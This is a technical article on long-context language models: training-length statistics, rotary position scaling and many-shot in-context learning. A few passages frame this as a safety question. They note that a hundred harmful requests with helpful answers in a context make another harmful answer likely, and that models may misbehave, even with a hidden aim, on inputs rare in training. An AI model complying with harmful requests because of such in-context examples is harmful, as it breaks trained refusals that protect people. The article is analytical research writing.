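# Long contexts and many-shot in-context learning as a shift in language model behavior at deployment

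## Why long contexts are unlike the text models were trained on

A language model is a neural network that predicts text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text it can use for a prediction is its context, and the largest context it accepts is its context window. A context may hold a one-line question, a book, or the record of a week's conversation.

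Developers build such models in two main stages, which Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), sets out in the usual way. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large corpus. Training lowers the predictive loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

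Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the training text. A token that the model gave probability 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave probability 1/100 adds 4.61. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example dialogues and training it on people's preferences between answers or on the outcomes of tasks. Both stages work by changing the weights, the network's adjustable numbers. Some of these changes give the model trained dispositions, which are ways of behaving such as refusing harmful requests or speaking as an AI assistant.

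A language model's weights normally stay fixed in deployment, but its behavior still changes with what it reads. For example, a model given three English sentences with French translations will translate a fourth without being told to. This change in predictions, which comes from the context and involves no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. Longer contexts leave more room for such changes, and contexts have grown much faster than the texts in training data. The result is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model is trained on and those it receives in use.

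### How little of the training text is long

Most documents in pretraining corpora are short. Freeburg (2026) measured public corpora in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* and found a median document length of 244 tokens in C4, 388 in FineWeb and 614 in DCLM, all collections of web pages. In the books portion of Dolma, another open corpus, the median is 77,297. That figure is rough, since Freeburg's re-check of that corpus drew only 54 documents, but it is more than a hundred times the median of any of the three web corpora. Books supply only 6 billion of Dolma's 3,059 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent, and the successor corpus, Dolma 3, has no source of books.

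Training sequences have a fixed length, so developers join these documents end to end to fill each sequence, a step called packing that both *DataSculpt* (2024) and *SkyLadder* (2025) describe. A special token marks each boundary between documents. Packing also splits long documents. Freeburg calculates that *Moby-Dick* becomes 35 fragments at 8,192 tokens per sequence. A single sequence of that length can hold about twenty web pages of median size. The last token in a sequence of such pages has more than 8,000 tokens before it, nearly all of them from unrelated pages.

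Some developers add a mask that prevents the model from using one document while it predicts another. Meta did so for Llama 3 and found that the mask made little difference in ordinary pretraining but mattered on very long sequences. The Chinese company DeepSeek packed documents without a mask for its V3 model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The choice makes little difference to what a model learns about distant text, because the earlier documents in a window are either masked or mostly useless for prediction. Training on an 8,192-token window therefore rarely requires the model to use text from that far back.

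Context windows were short for most of training. The reports on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 give the number of training tokens at each sequence length, as do Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

| Report | Tokens at the main length | Tokens at greater lengths | Share at the main length |
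|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (405B model) | 15.6 trillion at 8,192 | about 0.8 trillion, rising to 128K | 95% |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 14.8 trillion at 4,096 | about 0.13 trillion at 32K and 128K | 99% |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | about 35 trillion at 4,096 | hundreds of billions at 32,768 | over 97% |
| *K2-Horizon* (375B model) | 15.1 trillion at 8,192 | 1.09 trillion at 32K, 0.50 at 128K, 0.32 at 512K | 89% |

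DeepSeek-V3's context extension came late in training. It consisted of 1,000 steps of 1,920 sequences at 32K tokens, then 1,000 steps of 480 sequences at 128K. Each phase used about 63 billion tokens, and together they made up under one percent of the training total. Both ran at about a thirtieth of the peak learning rate (the setting that scales each adjustment of the weights). K2-Horizon's stages at 128K and 512K also came late, and ran at a tenth of the peak.

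Training stages with long windows can also consist mostly of short text. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports extending a model's window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens with a mix that was 66 percent short-context data. The last mid-training stage in *ZGCM-1* (2026) has a 256K window and about 180 billion tokens, of which 128 billion come from texts of 16K tokens or less and only 31 billion from texts above 64K. Developers include short texts to preserve the model's ability on ordinary inputs, but they would also struggle to fill the longest windows with natural documents. Of the 22.3 million documents of at least 8K tokens in the *Olmo 3* pool, which was drawn from scientific PDFs, only about 12,200 (one in 1,800) exceed a million tokens.

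### What models accept now

By the end of 2026, context windows of a million tokens, enough to hold *Moby-Dick* three times, are common. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with windows of this size, while most K2-Horizon models stop at 512K. A few systems have longer windows. The survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) lists MiniMax-01 in its table of open models, with a window of 4 million tokens in January 2025 and training lengths of up to 1 million. A user could therefore give that model a context four times longer than any sequence in its training.

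DeepSeek-V4 is also the main exception to the budgets above. DeepSeek trained the smaller of its two versions on 32 trillion tokens and raised the sequence length from 4K to 16K, 64K and finally 1 million. It used ordinary attention for the first trillion tokens. At the 64K stage it introduced sparse attention, in which each token draws on a selected part of the earlier text, and kept it for the rest of training. This seems to mean that most of the 32 trillion tokens were in sequences of 64K or more. Freeburg's estimate that over 95 percent of pretraining happens at 8,192 tokens or less is based on four earlier model families and does not fit this one.

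How much this changes depends on what the sequences contained. DeepSeek made a particular effort to collect long documents, especially scientific papers and technical reports. It also packed documents together and, this time, masked them from one another. With masking, a model learns no more about distant text from a 64K sequence of short web pages than it would from the same pages separately. Window length is therefore no longer a good proxy for how much long text a model has learned from, and document length is a better one.

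There is a way to make this exact. For a corpus of training pieces $s$ with lengths $|s|$, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count the pairs of tokens that lie exactly $i$ apart, in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*:

$$f(i) = \sum_{s} \max(|s| - i,\ 0)$$

A 400-token document contains 399 pairs of adjacent tokens, one pair 399 tokens apart, and none farther apart. Even in a corpus made entirely of full windows, only about a sixteenth of all pairs would fall in the top quarter of distances. Real document lengths lower that share further. When SlimPajama, a widely used pretraining corpus, is cut to 2,048-token windows, less than 5 percent of pairs are at least 1,536 tokens apart.

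To find out whether this matters, An and colleagues pretrained two small models (1.3 billion parameters) on that corpus, one with a 2,048-token window and one with 4,096. After every 10 billion tokens of training, they hid four six-digit numbers in a context and recorded the model's effective length, the greatest length at which it could retrieve at least two of them. The model with the longer window reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But both models had seen a distance of 1,280 tokens about 100 billion times when their effective length reached 1,280. Exposure to the distance, rather than the nominal window, predicted the ability to retrieve across it. Although two small models are weak evidence for a general law, the pattern fits larger models of that time, such as Llama 3.1 70B, which accepted 128K tokens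 but had an effective length of 64K on the retrieval-heavy RULER benchmark. Newer models may do much better, and the next section describes how developers extend the window.

Post-training data is shorter still, at least where developers have published it. The main fine-tuning mix in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* averages 846 tokens and 4.7 turns per example. Long-context examples, which average about 38,000 tokens, make up 0.11 percent of the mix. The preference data averages about 1,000 tokens. So Llama 3 learned much of its behavior as an assistant from exchanges that would fit on two or three pages. More recent developers have started to close this gap for one kind of use, agent work, in which a model uses tools over many steps to complete a task. From the start of context extension, *K2-Horizon*'s training data includes records of such runs.

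### The rare-input argument

These numbers matter for safety because of an argument for trusting predictors, here called the rare-input argument. It goes like this.

1. Pretraining lowers the predictive loss averaged over the training text.
2. Suppose that on some kind of input the model misbehaves, in the sense that it predicts something other than what such text would really continue with. Let these inputs supply a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens, and let the misbehavior cost an extra loss of $\delta$ on each. It then raises the average loss by $\varepsilon\delta$.
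3. If the inputs are common, that cost is large and training will tend to remove the misbehavior. If they are rare, removing it gains almost nothing.
4. So a model with a very low loss can still misbehave, but only on inputs that were rare in its training. This holds whatever the source of the misbehavior, whether a harmless quirk or something like a hidden aim.

The conclusion is reassuring as long as deployment resembles training, which may not be true for long contexts. In K2-Horizon's largest model, the two stages at 512K supplied 1.9 percent of the training tokens, so at most that share of predictions had more than 128K tokens of context. If the model misbehaved only on those predictions, and this added 0.1 to the loss on each, the overall average loss would rise by at most 0.002. This average somewhat understates the pressure to correct the misbehavior, because in the final stages the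 weights are updated only on the sequences from those stages. Natural text of more than a million tokens makes up a far smaller share of training.

Three qualifications apply before drawing anything alarming from this.

Weak training pressure against a behavior is not evidence that a model has that behavior. The same weights process short and long contexts, and most of what a model learns about grammar or arithmetic at a distance of 50 tokens should still hold at 50,000. Models might still misbehave in long contexts, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

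"Rare" must also be defined by kind: an input is rare if the training data contained few inputs that the model processes in much the same way. If it meant only that the training data contained no exact match, every input in deployment would be rare, since almost any passage of a few dozen words is unique, and the argument would offer no assurance about any of them. A token count is not enough to tell whether a context is rare in kind, and a context that looks strange to a person may be routine for the network, or the reverse.

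The third point, and the most important for what follows, is that the argument covers bad prediction, which is not the same as harm. If a context contains a hundred harmful requests, each with a helpful answer, the most likely continuation after the next request is another helpful answer. A model that gives this answer is predicting well. It violates a disposition instilled in post-training, but the predictive loss never penalized such answers.

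### Two kinds of novelty

A long context can be new to a model in two ways. The first is through its length, because it includes token positions and distances between tokens that were rare in training. An uncut novel of 280,000 tokens is new in this way to a model trained only on fragments of novels, even though nothing in the novel is unusual.

A long context can also be new in what it contains. A worked example in the context is called a shot, and "many-shot" means hundreds or thousands of them. At 60 tokens each, a hundred shots take up 6,000 tokens, which fits inside the window Llama 3 had before any extension, so none of the positions are new. But an assistant that has already given the same sort of answer a hundred times in a row is new to a model whose post-training dialogues ran to about five turns. Days of dialogue with one person, or an agent's log of several thousand steps, tend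 to be new in both position and content.

More training on long sequences, such as scientific PDFs, should help models handle unfamiliar distances between tokens. But those documents won't contain a hundred consistent bad examples or a user who has been arguing with the model for days. An experiment can separate the effects of length and content by replacing the examples with the same number of tokens of neutral text. If the behavior still changes, length alone is enough to cause it; otherwise, the content is responsible.

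When the content of a long context changes a model's behavior, there are two accounts of how. The first is that the context selects among behaviors the model has already learned. Pretraining taught the model to continue text by all sorts of writers, so a hundred rude answers are evidence that this writer is rude, and they make another rude answer more likely. The second is that the context acts like training data. Processing the examples changes the model's internal state much as fine-tuning on them would change its weights, and this can produce behavior that no training text taught.

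If long contexts only select among behaviors a model already has, then everything they could bring out is present when training ends. Testers could hope to find those behaviors with short prompts, and developers could hope to train them away. The rare-input argument would still apply, because rare contexts could bring out behaviors that common ones don't. If long contexts can also teach the model new behaviors, the set of inputs on which it misbehaves is not fixed at release. Low pretraining loss would then be evidence that the model learns well, but not of what it will learn from the text people give it.

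## How a model trained on short text is made to read long text

A model trained on 8,192-token sequences has never related two tokens that lie 50,000 apart, and the usual way of encoding positions makes it fail on inputs only slightly longer than those it was trained on. To make it accept longer inputs, developers normally change the position encoding and then train the model for a while on longer sequences. The change to the encoding is simple arithmetic, but it is harder to establish what the further training achieves.

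### Attention scores and rotation

Most large language models are transformers, networks that pass information between tokens by a mechanism called attention. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. From the layer's internal vector for each token, a head computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token $i$ against each token $j$ up to that point, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

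$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $z_i$ is the head's output for token $i$.

In this form the score takes no account of distance. A key gets the same score one token back as it would 5,000 tokens back. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), the standard encoding in current models, brings distance in by rotation. It splits the $d$ numbers of each query and key into $d/2$ pairs, treats every pair as a point in a plane, and turns that point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, give the speed of pair $m$, counting from 0, as

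$$\theta_m = b^{-2m/d} \text{ radians per token}$$

with a base $b$ that is typically 10,000. Because both vectors turn, only the difference between their angles affects the product, and the score depends on how far apart the tokens are. Written out pair by pair, it is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m=0}^{d/2-1} a_m \cos\big(\theta_m (i-j) + \phi_m\big)$$

where $a_m$ (the product of the two points' distances from the origin) and $\phi_m$ (the angle between them before rotation) come from the content of the tokens.

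In a head with $d = 128$ and a base of 10,000, the fastest of the 64 pairs turns by one radian per token and completes a circle every 6.3 tokens. The slowest needs about 54,400 tokens, so training on sequences of 8,192 tokens covers only 15 percent of its circle, or 54 degrees. This training takes 50 of the pairs through every angle, but the other 14 do not complete a circle.

Over 131,072 tokens, this model's slowest pair makes 2.4 turns, and most of the angles it reaches did not occur in training. Suppose the head uses this pair to find earlier tokens whose content matches the query, so that $\phi_m$ is zero for a match. During training, the cosine always lay between 0.59 and 1, so a match always raised the score. Past a distance of 13,600 tokens, the cosine becomes negative, and the same match lowers the score.

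In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model with RoPE and tested it at twice its training length. On each of three RULER benchmark tasks, which require a model to find short facts hidden in a long text, it scored 0.0 percent across 500 trials.

Longer text also causes attention dilution, a problem unrelated to rotation. Attention weights must sum to one, so every added token reduces the weight left for the others. If one relevant token scores 8 points above all the others, it gets 27 percent of the weight among 8,192 tokens and 2 percent among 131,072. The common countermeasure is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows with length, which gives high-scoring tokens a larger share of the weight.

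### Bringing the angles back into range

The simplest repair is to divide every position by 16. Token 131,072 then has the angles that token 8,192 used to have, and no pair leaves the range it covered in training. This is position interpolation (PI). Its two main successors, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN, treat fast and slow pairs differently. If $F$ is the extension factor (here 16), each method multiplies the speed $\theta_m$ by a factor $\gamma_m$:

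$$\gamma_m^{\text{PI}} = \frac{1}{F}, \qquad \gamma_m^{\text{NTK}} = F^{-2m/(d-2)}, \qquad \gamma_m^{\text{YaRN}} = \frac{1-\kappa_m}{F} + \kappa_m$$

In YaRN, $\kappa_m$ rises from 0 for slow pairs to 1 for fast ones. For the example head, the number of tokens in a full turn becomes:

| Pair | Unscaled | PI | NTK-aware | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest ($m=0$) | 6.3 | 101 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Middle ($m=32$) | 628 | 10,053 | 2,569 | between 628 and 10,053 |
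| Slowest ($m=63$) | 54,410 | 870,560 | 870,560 | 870,560 |

Position interpolation keeps every rotation angle within the range seen in training but makes nearby positions harder to tell apart. When the context is extended sixteenfold, the angle between neighboring tokens in the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions shrinks from one radian to a sixteenth of a radian. Some heads attend to the token just before the current one, and Wang and colleagues point out that scaling shifts their attention to tokens further back.

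A Reddit user, bloc97, proposed NTK-aware scaling in June 2023. It leaves the fastest pair unchanged, slows the slowest by the full factor of 16, and spreads the change over the pairs between. This is equivalent to raising the base from 10,000 to about 167,000, and many recipes describe the step simply as a larger base. The method preserves short distances well but lets some slow pairs turn further than they did in training. Pair 55, for instance, made 0.48 of a turn in training and makes 0.68 at the new length. YaRN avoids most of this by slowing the slow pairs by the full factor, leaving the fast ones unchanged, and blending the two for the pairs between. It also rescales the attention scores to offset dilution.

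All three methods treat every head alike, although heads differ greatly in how many tokens they effectively attend to. Wang and colleagues measured this number, which for weights $\alpha_j$ can be taken as $1/\sum_j \alpha_j^2$. In Llama 3 8B, one head in the first layer spread its attention over a few hundred tokens, and over more as the context grew, while a head in layer 29 stayed at one or two tokens at every length. Their method, AdaRoPE, learns separate speeds and score factors for each head while the rest of the network stays frozen. It outperformed YaRN on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both with and without further training on long text.

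### Scaled models that ignore distant text

Scaling alone stops a model from breaking down, but it doesn't make the model use the extra text. Gelberg and colleagues tested a YaRN-scaled model on inputs of up to twice its training length, and on the same inputs cropped to the training length. In both conditions, the perplexity (the exponential of the predictive loss) stayed steady, but the model couldn't retrieve a fact that was far from the question.

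Perplexity does not reveal this because most tokens are predictable from the text just before them, and a fact 12,000 tokens back helps predict very few. In the rare-input argument, this means $\varepsilon$ is tiny, so failures on those few tokens barely raise the average loss. The same is true when the loss is measured on long documents, where only a small minority of predictions depend on such distant facts.

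Gelberg and colleagues attribute the failure to the different roles of attention heads. Positional heads attend by position, for instance to the previous token, and rely mainly on the fast pairs, which YaRN leaves alone. Semantic heads attend by content and rely mainly on the slow pairs, which every scaling method compresses. The change in angle grows with distance, so it disturbs content matching most at the long range the extension was meant to reach. YaRN also creates a mismatch between the fast and slow pairs. With a factor of 16, a token 16,000 positions back has the usual angles for that distance in its fast pairs but the angles of a token 1,000 positions back in its slow pairs, a combination that never occurred in training.

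The direct evidence for this is thin. Gelberg and colleagues report results for one positional head and one semantic head in a small Qwen2.5 model (half a billion parameters), using YaRN to double the context window. The positional head's average attention hardly changed, while the semantic head shifted its weight among the tokens around a hidden fact. The general dilemma still seems sound. If the slowly rotating pairs keep their speed, they reach angles the model didn't see in training, and if they slow down, the attention scores between distant tokens change. A model can learn to cope with either only through more training.

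Gelberg and colleagues propose a method called DroPE, which removes the position encoding near the end of pretraining and then trains the model briefly at the original length. A transformer without RoPE still has some information about order, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. It could in principle train this way from the start, but it learns more slowly. Without RoPE, if a text repeats a single token, all keys are identical, every attention weight at position $i$ is $1/i$, and the gradient for the queries and keys is zero. Real text is more varied, but at the start of training all token vectors are small and nearly alike. RoPE breaks this near-uniformity immediately, but Gelberg and colleagues prove that without RoPE it persists through the layers.

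A model trained with RoPE for 14 billion tokens and without it for the last 2 billion matched the perplexity of one trained with RoPE throughout. At twice its training context length, it found a specified fact among distractors 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for NTK-aware scaling and under 1 percent for YaRN. SmolLM, an existing model with 360 million parameters, was also converted to work without RoPE. It recovered over 95 percent of its short-context performance within 5 billion tokens of training, then scored 75 percent on a simpler retrieval test, compared with 48 percent for the original model with YaRN.

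The advantage looks smaller in larger models. On three tasks with long documents, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 after conversion to DroPE, 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling, and 20.0 unmodified. The comparison also slightly favors DroPE, because the scaled versions of these existing models had no further training. Developers who scale RoPE nearly always train on long text afterwards, and the results don't show whether DroPE would beat scaling followed by that training.

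### Olmo 3's extension stage

*Olmo 3* gives an unusually complete public account of this training. The Allen Institute for AI extended the context windows of two models to 65,536 tokens by training the 7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model on 100 billion. For the larger model, this took about one day on 1,024 GPUs, out of roughly 47 days of training for the base model.

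Olmo 3 compares a larger RoPE base, position interpolation and YaRN, and reports the best RULER scores when YaRN is applied only to the layers with full attention. The other three-quarters of the model's layers use a sliding window, in which a token can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Longer text doesn't increase the maximum distance between tokens in those layers, so their position angles don't need adjusting.

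Long text came from a pool of 639 billion tokens, nearly all of it scientific PDFs that the institute had converted to plain text. The developers ran a standard compression program on the documents and dropped the fifth that shrank the most, which tend to be repetitive, and the fifth that shrank the least. They also tried selecting documents by long-range dependence, using another model to find tokens that are easier to predict with 128K tokens of context than with 4K, but this did no better than the compression filter.

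The developers found that most long documents give no practice in tasks such as collecting information from a whole text, so they added such tasks to some of the PDFs. Their program split each of these documents into sections, picked out its most characteristic phrases, and gave them to an earlier Olmo model, along with passages containing them for some tasks. The model wrote questions about how often certain words occur, or restated the material as a quiz, a debate, a dinner-party conversation or one of several other forms. The program then inserted the results at random points in the document. Adding this material improved RULER scores compared with training on natural documents alone.

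The developers packed several documents into each training sequence and masked them from one another. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes an extension that reuses Olmo 3's long-document mix, adds that with such masking the position count restarts at each new document. In *From 128K to 4M*, NVIDIA instead let Llama 3.1 8B attend freely across document boundaries while extending it to windows of 1, 2 and 4 million tokens, because this sped up adaptation to the new angles. Training used only 1 billion tokens, or 250 sequences at the longest setting. Without a mask, training includes very long distances between tokens, but mostly between tokens in unrelated texts.

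Olmo 3's recipe lets the model use text at distances it could not handle before, but the model is still noticeably worse at using distant text than near text. The 32-billion-parameter version scores 96.1 on RULER at 4,096 tokens, 86.2 at 32,768 and 79.7 at 65,536. On HELMET, a more varied suite that the developers kept aside until the end, its score falls from 52.1 at 8K tokens to 43.2 at 65K.

Extending the 7-billion-parameter model to longer contexts has been difficult. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) describes extending it to 256K by training on 20 billion tokens, with three choices of data. On the longest questions of the LongBench v2 benchmark, the model scored 22.5 percent after training on short documents only, 22.2 percent with random long documents in the mix, and 25.0 percent with long documents chosen for long-range dependence. The questions are multiple choice with four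 options, so none of the three models did better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Choosing documents this way may still help, as the model trained on them also scored higher on a retrieval test, with 15.2 percent against 13.7 percent for the model trained on random long documents.

### Short-context scores are a poor guide

Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model and Llama 3.1 8B score 94.9 and 95.6 on RULER at 4,096 tokens, but 68.0 and 86.9 at 65,536. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this gap in the architecture. They pretrained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, then extended their context windows by training them on the same 10 billion tokens of long sequences. The models differed in whether they normalized queries and keys, whether several heads shared one set of keys and values, whether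 some layers used sliding windows, and whether pretraining sequences had 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Well-known models had already used each of these options.

After extension, scores on HELMET at 32K ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Almost none of the measures taken before extension predicted these scores. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in final scores that each measure accounts for.

| Measure | $R^2$ |
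|---|---|
| Training loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
| Average of 16 standard benchmarks before extension | 0.17 |
| HELMET at 8K before extension | 0.32 |
| Training loss at the end of extension | 0.06 |
| Number of harmful design choices (0 to 4) | 0.67 |

The design choices did much more damage together than separately. Sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model whose heads had their own keys and values, and by about 9 points in models whose heads shared them. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that each choice makes attention a little less flexible, and that a model can tolerate only a limited loss of flexibility. Even after 50 billion tokens of extension, the worst design still scored lower than the Llama 3 design had after 1 billion.

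The 26 models were trained on the same data and were about the same size, so their short-context scores varied too little to predict much, which helps explain the low $R^2$ values. Short-context scores would surely predict more across models of very different sizes. But the comparison is the right one for a developer choosing between similar designs. It also matters for testing, because two models can score almost the same on short prompts and very differently on long ones. Bertsch and colleagues measured only abilities, not refusals or other trained dispositions.

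### Ten million tokens, or eight thousand at a time

Standard attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the input's length. An input of 10 million tokens has about 1.5 million times as many pairs as one of 8,192. Some companies now build models for inputs of this size. Mirendil (2026) announced in November that its coding model Fern can take in up to 10 million tokens, which the company says is enough for days of an agent's work.

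A large window doesn't guarantee that a model uses it well. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a retrieval score of 92.6 percent on RULER at 4 million tokens, near this scale. Savant's sparse attention keeps the computation per token constant at any length. The model also scores 68 percent on LongBench v2, where the extended Olmo 3 models scored close to chance. Finding facts in very long inputs is thus no longer the obstacle it was for the small models in the DroPE experiments.

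Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, instead fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, to handle long documents without ever having a long context. The model works within a limit of 8,000 tokens and has two tools. One reads a chosen stretch of the document, and the other starts a fresh copy of the model on a subtask and returns its answer. For a question such as how often something occurs, the model and its copies keep halving the document until each piece is short enough to read, then add up the counts as they are returned. When order matters, as in tracking a variable that keeps changing, each copy reads the next piece, updates a running record and passes it to the next copy.

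Models did not do this well without training. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest, but it used up more than $300 on a 100-question test by starting far too many copies, and then overcounted. After training on worked demonstrations, the small model compared with GPT-5.4, which received each document whole, as follows (in percent):

| Document length | RULER, 8K pieces | RULER, GPT-5.4 | OOLONG, 8K pieces | OOLONG, GPT-5.4 |
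|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10K | 94.9 | 95.4 | 60.6 | 71.8 |
| 40K | 92.9 | 95.4 | 53.5 | 60.0 |
| 80K | 88.5 | 95.4 | 56.1 | 53.9 |
| 160K | 86.8 | 92.9 | 46.4 | 55.6 |
| 320K | 85.8 | 95.4 | 47.0 | 47.9 |

OOLONG tests totals and comparisons over hundreds of small items. Each of its figures is based on only 30 questions, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the broad pattern is still informative. GPT-5.4 retrieves single facts as well at 320K tokens as at 10K, but its OOLONG score falls by a third, so a model can score well on retrieval and still have a poor grasp of the context as a whole. The small model found every hidden fact at every length, but on a task of listing the most common words in a document, its score fell from 100 percent at 10K to 18 percent at 320K because each copy passed on only part of its count.

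Splitting the text among copies of the model avoids unfamiliar distances between tokens, because no copy has more than 8,000 tokens in its context. Most copies still receive unfamiliar content, because they act on instructions that another copy wrote.

### What the long documents teach

Extension training gives a model practice with long distances between tokens, but on a narrow selection of text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists books, wikis and papers as the typical sources of long data, which developers then repeat or supplement with synthetic text. In the mix for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, about 465,000 documents are longer than 32K tokens. With masking in place, only these documents gave the model practice with distances beyond that length. About 62 percent of them are PDFs with machine-written quizzes and dialogues inserted. A model can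 learn from such documents that a definition on page 2 still matters on page 80, but it can learn little from them about how an assistant should behave late in a long conversation.

Post-training could supply this, but it often uses short examples even when the context window is very long. After extending Llama's context window to as many as 4 million tokens, NVIDIA fine-tuned the model to follow instructions using only short examples, and kept that stage brief to avoid damaging the new long-context ability. The assistant's behavior a million tokens into a context is then an extrapolation from its behavior in short exchanges, though it may well be a good one.

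That extrapolation also matters more as extension improves. A model that uses only the most recent 8,192 tokens is unaffected by anything a user put earlier, but once it can use distant text, examples at the start of a very long context can influence the answer at the end.

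## Learning ordinary tasks from hundreds or thousands of examples

A model that can use distant text can learn from a whole training set placed in its context. A bank customer's question, labeled by topic, takes about 27 tokens, so a window of 80,000 tokens can hold nearly 3,000 labeled questions. Harmless tasks like this are a good place to start because post-training does little to counteract the effect of the examples.

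The first large study, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024), found that Google's Gemini 1.5 did better at both classification and text generation with many examples than with the usual handful. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi et al., 2024) tested open models at about the same time and looked more closely at how the examples help. The models sorted short texts from five datasets into 6 to 151 categories, depending on the dataset. The table gives the best accuracy (in percent) that three versions of Llama 2 reached with randomly chosen examples.

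| Dataset | Labels | 4K window | 32K window | 80K window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 90.0 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 75.6 | 77.2 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 82.4 | 88.1 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of the 80K version by 36.8 points on average, and some tasks were still improving past 2,000. Part of the gain comes from covering more topics. Ten random examples from Banking-77 leave at least 67 of its 77 topics without an example, while 1,500 give each topic about 19.

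Fine-tuning on the same examples was often no better than in-context learning. With small training sets, in-context learning generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. On Clinic-150, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning ever beat in-context learning with an equal number of examples. Full fine-tuning usually overtook in-context learning, but only with far more examples than the context could hold.

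More examples don't always help. On Clinic-150, the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B leveled off early, and some of their improvement came from no longer producing labels that weren't on the list. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's score on OpenBookQA, a knowledge test, fell from 76 to 73 percent when the number of examples rose from 256 to 512.

### Looking up similar cases

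A model given 1,000 questions labeled by topic could work out a general rule for assigning topics, or it could find the few questions that most resemble the new one and copy their labels. Bertsch and colleagues think long contexts help mainly in the second way.

Some of their evidence comes from choosing examples separately for each test question, using a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the question. On Banking-77, this beat random choice by 51.5 points with one example but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. This is expected if the model looks up similar examples, since a large random set probably already contains some.

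A more direct test restricted the model's attention. The examples were divided into blocks, and each example could attend only to its own block, the two before it and the first block in the context. Only the test question could attend to everything. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95 percent of the accuracy of full attention. The model apparently didn't need to relate distant examples to one another while processing them. This isn't quite conclusive, because information can move a block or two further with each layer, so it could still cross much of the context.

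The effects of example order are only partly consistent with pure lookup, in which the model copies the label of the closest match. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many predictions as shuffling 10 did, which is consistent with lookup. But grouping the examples by label lowered accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points at 1,169 examples, and under pure lookup the match's neighbors shouldn't matter. An example seems to be useful only if it appears near examples with other labels, perhaps because the contrast shows which features of the text matter.

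Lookup also counts as learning in the ordinary sense. Nearest-neighbor classification, one of the oldest methods in machine learning, stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. It can learn a labeling that nobody has used before.

### Worked solutions

Looking up similar examples should be less useful in mathematics, where two problems can look alike and need different methods. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 worked solutions to math problems or detective-story questions. Models did worse with the examples whose questions most resembled the new one than with unselected examples or even the least similar ones. On Banking-77, the most similar examples had worked best.

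Extra worked solutions made results unstable in models that answer without an extended reasoning phase, and sometimes lowered the scores of even Llama 3.3 70B. Reasoning models mostly improved. On geometry, Qwen3-14B scored 66.2 percent with 16 examples, 65.1 percent with 64, and 73.1 percent with 128, and its reasoning before each answer was 24 percent shorter with 128 examples than with 16. On the detective stories, however, its score fell from 76.0 percent with 16 examples to 72.7 percent with 128.

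Chung and colleagues argue that the models learn procedures from the solutions. To test this, they kept every question and final answer but replaced all the explanations with a copy of the first one. This made almost no difference with 16 examples. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points and Qwen3-14B's by 2.5, so the models do use some information in the explanations. But Qwen3-8B still gained 8.1 points from the extra examples with the copied explanation, compared with 9.4 with the original ones. Most of its improvement must have come from something else, such as the questions and answers.

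Models did better with solutions they had written themselves than with the dataset's solutions or a stronger model's, even when their own solutions reached wrong answers. This advantage shrank as models became more capable. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model can follow its own reasoning more easily. The examples may also teach the model very little and mainly prompt it to work in a way that already suits it.

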